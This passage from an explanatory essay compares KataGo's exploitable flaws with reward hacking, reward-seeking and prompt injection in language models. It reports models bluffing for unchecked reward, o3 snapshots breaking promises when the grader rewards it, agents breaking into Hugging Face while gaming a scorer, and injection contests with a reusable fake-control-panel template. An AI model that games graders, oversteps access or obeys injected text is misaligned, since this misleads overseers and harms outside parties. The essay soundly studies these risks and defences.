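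Ordinary tests can also miss this kind of hack. On 14 real sets of access rules, the padded model had the highest F1 because citing nearly every feature happened to score well there, so anyone choosing a model by F1 alone would have picked the hacked one.

### Paying for an answer nobody checked

A reward can go wrong even if its checker makes no mistakes, because it can also give credit for things the checker never examined. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether short Python functions were correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. It could also answer "correct", but no finite set of tests can prove that for every input.

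One function computed a term of an arithmetic progression, and its buggy version subtracted 2 instead of 1. For the fifth term of a progression that starts at 1 and goes up by 2, the correct function returns 9 and the buggy one returns 7, so this input is a valid counterexample.

The model received a reward of *b* for answering "correct", which was not checked, and *r* for a valid counterexample. If its counterexamples to a buggy program work with probability *p*, attempting one earns *pr* on average, while bluffing by calling the program correct always earns *b*. Bluffing therefore earns more when *pr* < *b*. One code model started with *p* = 0.735, so the reward for a valid counterexample had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct" to remove the advantage of bluffing.

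The researchers tested this threshold on code, logic and school mathematics, using models with 1.5 billion to 3.8 billion parameters. Runs that started far enough below the threshold usually ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, and no run that started above it did. But when the reward for counterexamples was much larger, with *pr*/*b* at 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

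The bluffing models could still tell true cases from false ones, but they gave the answer that earned more reward. In the logic task, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activations before reinforcement learning. When they applied it to models that later bluffed, it still ranked a random true case above a random false one 92% to 99% of the time. KataGo, by contrast, misjudged the loop itself, so it had no better answer to give.

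### When a model aims at the grader

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A program that plays a boat-racing game can learn to go round in circles collecting points without any concept of a reward, which is hacking without reward-seeking. A language model might also seek reward without hacking, for example by writing a genuine program only because it expects a grader to catch a fake one. Training has no way to penalise this, since the program is good.

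Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two kinds of honest model apart. They took snapshots from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot, each on a different set of invented documents. According to one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Then they gave both copies a coding task that a model could finish only by breaking a promise.

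| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late snapshot's honesty therefore depended on what it had learned about the grader, and it kept its promise in most cases when it had learned that honesty would be rewarded. In 14 coding tests, snapshots also tended to side with the grader more often as training continued, although the trend varied from test to test.

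The researchers ran a similar comparison on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and on a version of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the cheating version. Training a model to exploit one kind of verifier may make it more responsive to graders' preferences in general.

RLVR doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This counts against Meinke's broader claim that models now become reward-seekers fairly consistently, but it doesn't undermine the o3 result, because it was one person's project during a training course and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways.

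An incident in July 2026 suggests that reward-seeking can matter outside such experiments. AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying why. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats.

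Meinke argues that training surely never rewarded breaking into Hugging Face, so the agents must have generalised from a habit of pursuing reward. That is plausible, but the investigators had to reconstruct the motive partly from the agents' own records, and noze notes that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. We also can't tell from the incident which part of training produced the habit.

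### Does more varied training help or hurt?

KataGo's weakness with loops shrank when its developers added more kinds of loop to its training. More varied training might help language models too, but working out what a grader scores highly can earn reward in many kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely on it more. If they are right, varied training could favour reward-seeking over skills that are useful in only one kind of task.

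Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training updates, split evenly across environments. A skill that is useful in only one environment gets 1,000 updates if there are 10 environments, but only 10 if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader checks may help in every environment, so that habit could get all 10,000 updates in both cases. If practice with one grader helps with the next, adding environments reduces practice at each specialised skill without reducing practice at working out what graders check. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common, which could help to test this idea.

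Training can spread a habit even if the reward doesn't depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with GRPO on a small table of possible actions, where the reward depended only on an action's quality. A trait that tended to accompany quality became more common although it was not rewarded itself, and a trait that accompanied poor quality became rarer. If no action had the trait, it could not spread. A model must therefore sometimes reason about its grader before training can make such reasoning common, just as it must sometimes solve a problem before RLVR can reinforce the solution.

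Even if this argument is right, varied training needn't be harmful overall, because it should also favour other skills that are useful in many environments, such as arithmetic and careful reading. Reward-seeking has an advantage over these skills only if it earns reward that they don't. It can earn a lot if each verifier has a different flaw, because a model that works out the flaw will outscore one that simply does the task. If the verifiers are accurate, doing the task well already earns full marks, and reasoning about the verifier mostly adds effort.

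This tension did not arise in Go because an accurate program scored every training game and the network received the rules as an input. Adding new positions could expose KataGo's mistakes, but it did not introduce a hidden grader for the program to infer.

Højmark and colleagues doubt that broader training can remove reward-seeking once a model has learned it. Adding positions with loops to KataGo's training helped because its flawed way of counting liberties lost games in those positions. But a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will do well in any new environment that has a grader, so training has nothing to correct. Its behaviour may differ from what the developer wanted only where no one is grading or where the grader makes mistakes. This makes the verifiers' accuracy at least as important as the variety of tasks.

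### Which hacks bear on the argument from Go?

A useful test is to rescore the model's training answers with the true reward. The absolute-value program, the copied hints, the padded explanations and the bluffs would all score worse. Correct scoring would have discouraged them, so they show that the training reward was inaccurate. These examples are good reasons not to trust a reward just because software computes it, but they don't support the claim that exact rewards leave weaknesses behind.

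Reward-seeking can pass this test. If the verifier is right about every training answer, a model that acts to satisfy the grader and a model that does what its developer wants can earn identical rewards. They differ only in situations that training didn't cover. Similarly, KataGo's flawed way of counting liberties survived because it agreed with the correct way on nearly every group that came up in self-play. This kind of reward-related failure does bear on the argument from Go. The o3 experiments are only partial evidence for it, because they don't establish that the graders in that run were accurate. If the graders sometimes rewarded hacks, that flawed signal may have taught the model to attend to the graders.

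The Go result also applies more directly to verifiers. A test suite may correctly classify almost every program that people write, just as KataGo correctly evaluated almost every ordinary position. But RLVR rewards a model for getting past the suite, so the suite's average-case accuracy on ordinary programs is weak evidence of how well it will work against that model. Developers could test a verifier by training a model specifically to find wrong answers that the verifier accepts, just as researchers trained a model to beat KataGo.

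Proof checkers leave much less room for hacking. If a person sets the statement to be proved and the checker works correctly, any proof it accepts establishes that statement. A compiler gives a much weaker guarantee, because a program can compile and still compute the wrong thing. The remaining risk with proofs lies mostly in the statement. If its assumptions accidentally contradict one another, the checker will correctly accept a proof of any conclusion, and a model allowed to write its own statement can choose an easy one.

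Bottman and Oblomkov also show the benefit of rewarding only answers that a program can confirm. In their logic task, a model could prove that a conclusion follows from given facts and rules, or show that it doesn't by listing everything that does. A program could check either kind of answer. When only valid proofs and lists were rewarded, the models gave the honest answer in 90% to 99.5% of the cases where other models had learned to bluff.

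A model that can't find a proof earns nothing under such a reward, so it learns nothing from that problem. Training on verifiable rewards is therefore most like KataGo's training when the task is formal proof. The signal can be exact, and any remaining gaps come from what the model tried and how well it generalised.

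## Does it matter if few users are optimized adversaries?

Most people who use an AI system want it to succeed. A student who asks KataGo to review a game isn't trying to trap it, and a mathematician who gives a language model a conjecture wants a proof. If nearly all use is like this, a weakness that appears only under attack may be a small defect in an excellent product. Someone could therefore accept all the Go results and still doubt that they should affect decisions about using such systems.

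### The case for judging systems by ordinary use

KataGo's history supports the objection. In the years between its release and the search by Wang and colleagues, it played superbly against the people who used it, and nobody is known to have exploited its weaknesses. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the passing trick may have lasted so long because it didn't affect games under human rules. If people could have won with it, someone might have found and fixed it years earlier. On this view, public use removes the flaws that hurt users, so most of the remaining flaws are ones users never meet.

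Many valuable uses have no opponent. For example, nobody chose the open problems in mathematics to exploit a particular model's blind spots, and a failed proof wastes little more than computing time.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) made an early version of this argument about image classifiers. Researchers were then publishing dozens of defences against tiny changes to a picture that make a classifier mislabel it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes too small to see, and could not find a compelling one. In the usual example, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Covering the sign with a bag or knocking it down would be easier and require no knowledge of machine learning. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway,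 because the wind also blows them over.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that other people had described as real, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE Atlas. Some would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. Academics had carried out others without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to.

Evidence from computer security supports the same conclusion. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics, so security teams have reasonably prioritized other threats. In 2023 slides, Apruzzese and colleagues describe a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, that found no incidents caused by adversarial examples. They explain that attackers take whichever route to a goal requires the fewest resources,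 so defenders should prepare for the most likely attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intrusions, since outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients and usually can't query it.

Google's researchers reached a similar conclusion about language models in 2026, after scanning public web pages for prompt injections. They found few advanced attacks, even though security researchers had published working ones the year before. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, they inferred that attackers had not yet "productionized this research at scale".

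### Attackers don't have to optimize

Evidence in the same slides makes the objection less reassuring. A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its working detector of phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a few of the others and found evasion tricks that were decades old.

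So these attackers found gaps in the detector's coverage without a powerful search. Someone who just tries things can get past a system if its gaps are large enough. The argument from Go is that an optimizer can find a gap, which doesn't imply that an optimizer is needed to find one.

KataGo's years without incident are also weak evidence about systems that handle money or private data. Beating a free Go program earns an attacker nothing, so few people had a reason to look for a reliable way to do it. Developers may also have kept fragile systems away from jobs where attackers would profit. In a University of Edinburgh article, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini says that people won't be able to deploy machine learning as widely as they would like if making models misbehave is trivial. To the extent that developers' caution explains why there have been few incidents, the low number doesn't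 justify relaxing that caution.

Once someone finds an exploit, others can use it without repeating most of the work of finding it, as an amateur showed by copying the cyclic attack by hand.

### What two public competitions found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives an idea of how much effort it takes to find attacks on language model agents. It describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and all 22 models failed at least once on every behaviour that the contest targeted.

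The organisers then selected 4,700 of the better attacks and ran them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. A single attack per scenario made the models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, the figure approached 100% for most models. Each attack had already worked on at least one model, so the test measures how well attacks transfer, not how hard they are to invent.

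*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with a harder task. Contestants had to hide instructions in material such as an email, a web page or a code file. To succeed, they usually had to get the agent to carry out the instructions and give a final reply that showed no sign of it. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make the agent mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

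Neither contest measures how often agents meet attackers in ordinary use, because every participant was an attacker. Dziemian and colleagues also gave contestants more information than most real attackers have, including the whole preceding conversation and the exact action to aim for, so they describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single message. The models tested are also old, and later ones have had more training against injections.

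The contests show that people can find such attacks without the computing power the Go adversary needed. The prize money came to less than $3 per successful attack in 2025 and less than $5 in 2026. These figures leave out the value of the contestants' time, but the amounts are low enough for a criminal group to copy the approach.

Reusing an attack was easier still. In 2026, one contestant wrote a template with a fake control panel and a statement that the model is inside a simulation. Small changes in its wording produced 63 successful attacks across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Attacks that worked on the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, also transferred best. A selected set of 44 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the target.

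### How much hostile text do agents meet?

Even when an agent's user is friendly, strangers may write much of what the agent reads. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion public web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases that suggest an injection, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

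Most of these were not attempts to rob anyone. With two further sources, the researchers had 15,387 injections, which they sorted by purpose (some had more than one):

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make the AI produce garbage | 8,469 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

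The researchers also tested whether models obey such text. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, each in four formats. Closed-source models followed the injected instruction in 0.6% of trials. Small open models followed it in 8% of trials when the page arrived as plain text. Plain text removes the clues that a passage was invisible to human readers.

As a rough estimate, a billion pages drawn at random from this crawl would include about 8,000 with injections. At those compliance rates, models would follow between 50 and 650 of them, usually producing a spoiled summary. A typical agent may encounter fewer injections, because popular sites have fewer than obscure ones. But it may also encounter more, because the crawl didn't cover private email or most pages behind a login and could have missed injections that sites show only to AI agents.

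Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and one appeared on 1,018 hosts. We would expect this repetition if people copy attacks instead of inventing them, although a search for familiar phrases will miss unfamiliar ones and so exaggerate the repetition.

More harmful attempts are also appearing. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Khodayari and colleagues. At that pace the number would triple in a year. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold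 in the wild* notes that Google's count drew on two to three billion crawled pages a month but left out social media, where strangers write nearly everything.

These reports show that people are trying, but not that they have caused large losses. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days that July. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The teams showed that the attacks were possible, but not how many criminals are attempting them.

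### When the adversary is a training process

Counting hostile users also misses systems that have no human users, such as the graders that score a model's answers in training. A grader can come under attack even if nobody involved is malicious. A training run with 1,000 updates and 2,000 answers per update sends the grader two million answers, more than all the attempts in the 2025 competition.

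*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) is an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, whose researchers helped to attack KataGo. It distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems that train or check it, such as a reward model or a model that critiques another model's work. The essay concedes that a main system with good aims would not necessarily be dangerous just because someone could exploit it. Its main concern is weak helpers, which are worse because the main system may learn the wrong aims by exploiting them.

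The pressure on a helper depends on its role. The essay rates the incentive to exploit a learned reward model as high, because the main system's score depends directly on it, and as low when the main system only imitates human examples, because it then gains nothing by fooling the helper. A tool that inspects a finished model faces less direct pressure, but some of that pressure can return if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes.

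These ratings are the essay's subjective judgements, but its basic point doesn't depend on them. The objection from ordinary use assumes that most inputs come from people who aren't looking for mistakes. That is true of a mathematician's questions to a model, but not of the answers a model submits to its grader during training.

### Failures without an attacker

A rare situation can also arise by accident. Large loops occur in professional Go every few years, and a program that misjudges them will give bad advice about those games even if neither player is trying to fool it. Gilmer and colleagues give examples from driving, including pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. They also cite an experiment by Amir Rosenfeld in which moving one object around the background of a picture sometimes made a detector miss or mislabel other objects.

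Such accidents are too rare to matter much for a Go program, but they could matter for a system that makes millions of decisions in which a single mistake can kill someone. Gleave and colleagues advise serious caution in such settings because the conditions a system is used in inevitably differ from those it was trained in.

Web agents can also fail because of injections that weren't meant to harm their users. Many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were there to keep automated visitors from copying a site's content. An agent on a legitimate errand may run into one and return random numbers to its user. Google's early scans found many injections in research papers, blog posts and security articles that explained the technique. An agent that mistakes an example for a real instruction could fail while summarising one of these articles.

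### Watching, patching and limiting a deployed system

Defenders can reply that nobody should expect a system to withstand every attack on its own. Email filters and antivirus software have faced real adversaries for decades, and they remain useful despite frequent failures because their operators keep updating them. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) similarly describes these injections as an evolving threat rather than a problem that a company solves once.

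Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker has to commit to a method first, because the defender can collect examples and train on them. KataGo's attackers had the advantage instead, because they could practise in private on a frozen copy of the program. By contrast, a company that runs a model on its own servers can count failed attempts, suspend accounts and change the model without warning.

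Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as a series of layers. The early layers stop attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of variants to see which get through. Later layers examine the few events that remain, and deep learning is most useful at the end. Because the verdict is delayed and draws on several layers, a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. An attack that fools one model in the laboratory may therefore fail against the whole system.

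Attackers can avoid some of this difficulty by practising on a model they can download. In the 2026 competition, that helped only against weaker targets. Of the selected attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models. The difficulty therefore gives developers little protection unless they have trained their models well against injections.

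Monitoring has limits. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment from the user because users tend to see only an agent's last message, and the record of its actions is too long for most people to check. Software can check that record, but it needs criteria for which actions are wrong. Recognising an attack doesn't always prevent it. In the web study, closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of trials, and in six cases a model identified the malicious instruction and still followed it.

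Limits on what an agent can do don't depend on recognising an attack, though in laboratory tests they also stopped the agent from completing some legitimate tasks. Patching works well when the harm is small or reversible, because the company can compensate early victims and stop the attack from spreading. It isn't enough when the first successful attack does irreversible damage.

### What would 500 successful attacks cost?

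An expected-loss calculation puts these considerations on one scale. Let *N* be the number of interactions, *h* the share that are hostile, *s* the chance that a hostile one succeeds, and *c* the average harm from a success. The expected loss is

*L* = *N* × *h* × *s* × *c*

Suppose a system has 1 billion interactions, one in a million is hostile, and half of the hostile ones succeed. That makes 1,000 attacks and 500 successes. Whether 500 is tolerable depends on the harm each one does:

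| Harm per successful attack | Total expected loss | Loss per interaction |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5,000 | $0.000005 |
| $10,000 | $5 million | $0.005 |
| $10 million | $5 billion | $5 |

If each interaction is worth one cent to its user, the system produces $10 million of value, and attacks outweigh this only if they do more than $20,000 of harm each on average. A wrong summary or an embarrassing reply does far less harm than that, but the theft of a company database could do far more.

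The calculation should also include ordinary errors. A system that goes wrong once in 1,000 friendly interactions makes about a million ordinary errors, or 2,000 for every successful attack. A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy by 0.1 percentage points would add another million errors to prevent at most 500 attacks. Some defences have lowered accuracy much more. The FAR.AI essay cites one that reduced it from 99.43% to 94% on a set of face images. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability when it trained GPT-5.6 against injections. Where it does exist, robustness may not be worth the lost accuracy for low-stakes uses.

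The hostile share, *h*, is the least certain part of the calculation because attackers adopt methods that work. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone publishes an easily copied attack, and that this raises *h* from one in a million to one in 1,000. Successful attacks would then rise from 500 to 500,000 that year. The expected number per year is 0.99 × 500 + 0.01 × 500,000, or about 5,500. Over 90% of that comes from years with such an attack, and there will probably be none in the next decade. We could therefore learn little about this risk from several years without one, just as we could not have predicted from KataGo's record before the attack that amateurs would soon be beating it.

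An attacker who fails can try again, which raises *s*. An attacker also chooses the target, so *c* is likely to be higher than the harm from a random error. Fast patching reduces the total harm. If a copied attack succeeds 500 times a day, blocking it after one day instead of ten prevents 4,500 successes.

Averages are of little use when a single successful attack would be catastrophic. If one interaction in a million is hostile and half of those attacks succeed, the chance of at least one success passes 50% after about 1.4 million interactions, which a popular system could reach in a day. The FAR.AI essay uses a similar standard: adversarial robustness would be solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause catastrophic outcomes, even if people could still trick them out of a bounded share of their resources.

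### Which uses need adversarial robustness?

Whether it matters that few users are optimized adversaries depends mostly on who can influence the inputs in a given use and how much harm the worst plausible single failure would do.

| Use | Who influences the inputs | Cost of one failure | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem, with a proof checker | A mathematician who wants a proof | Wasted computing time | Average-case performance |
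| Reviewing Go games | A player who wants to learn | Bad advice about one position | Average-case performance |
| Filtering spam | Spammers, all the time | One unwanted message | Frequent updates |
| Summarising web pages | Strangers, in part | A misleading summary | Monitoring, and input that shows which text was hidden |
| Recognising road signs for a car | Weather, chance and the occasional vandal | A fatal crash | Safe behaviour when recognition fails |
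| Reading email and making payments | Anyone who can send an email | Stolen money or data | Limits on payments and on what email can trigger |
| Grading answers in training | The model in training | A bad habit that spreads through the model | A grader that survives deliberate attempts to fool it |
| Refusing help with weapons of mass destruction | Anyone with access | Possibly many deaths | Adversarial robustness, plus independent safeguards |

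The objection from ordinary use succeeds in the first two rows. It would be a mistake to withhold a theorem prover because someone could write a problem that makes it fail. Constant exposure to adversaries is also tolerable when each failure does little harm, as in spam filtering. Driving needs care even without adversaries, because inputs that the system handles badly can arise by chance.

The Go result matters most in the last three rows, where someone or something has a reason to search for failures and one success can do lasting damage. In these uses, a high score on ordinary inputs is weak evidence of safety, and a long period without attacks adds less evidence than it seems to.

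A use can also move to a different row without any change to the model. An assistant that only summarises email can do limited harm when it follows an injected instruction. If its developer then connects it to a bank account, the same mistake can empty the account, even though the assistant's benchmark scores are unchanged.
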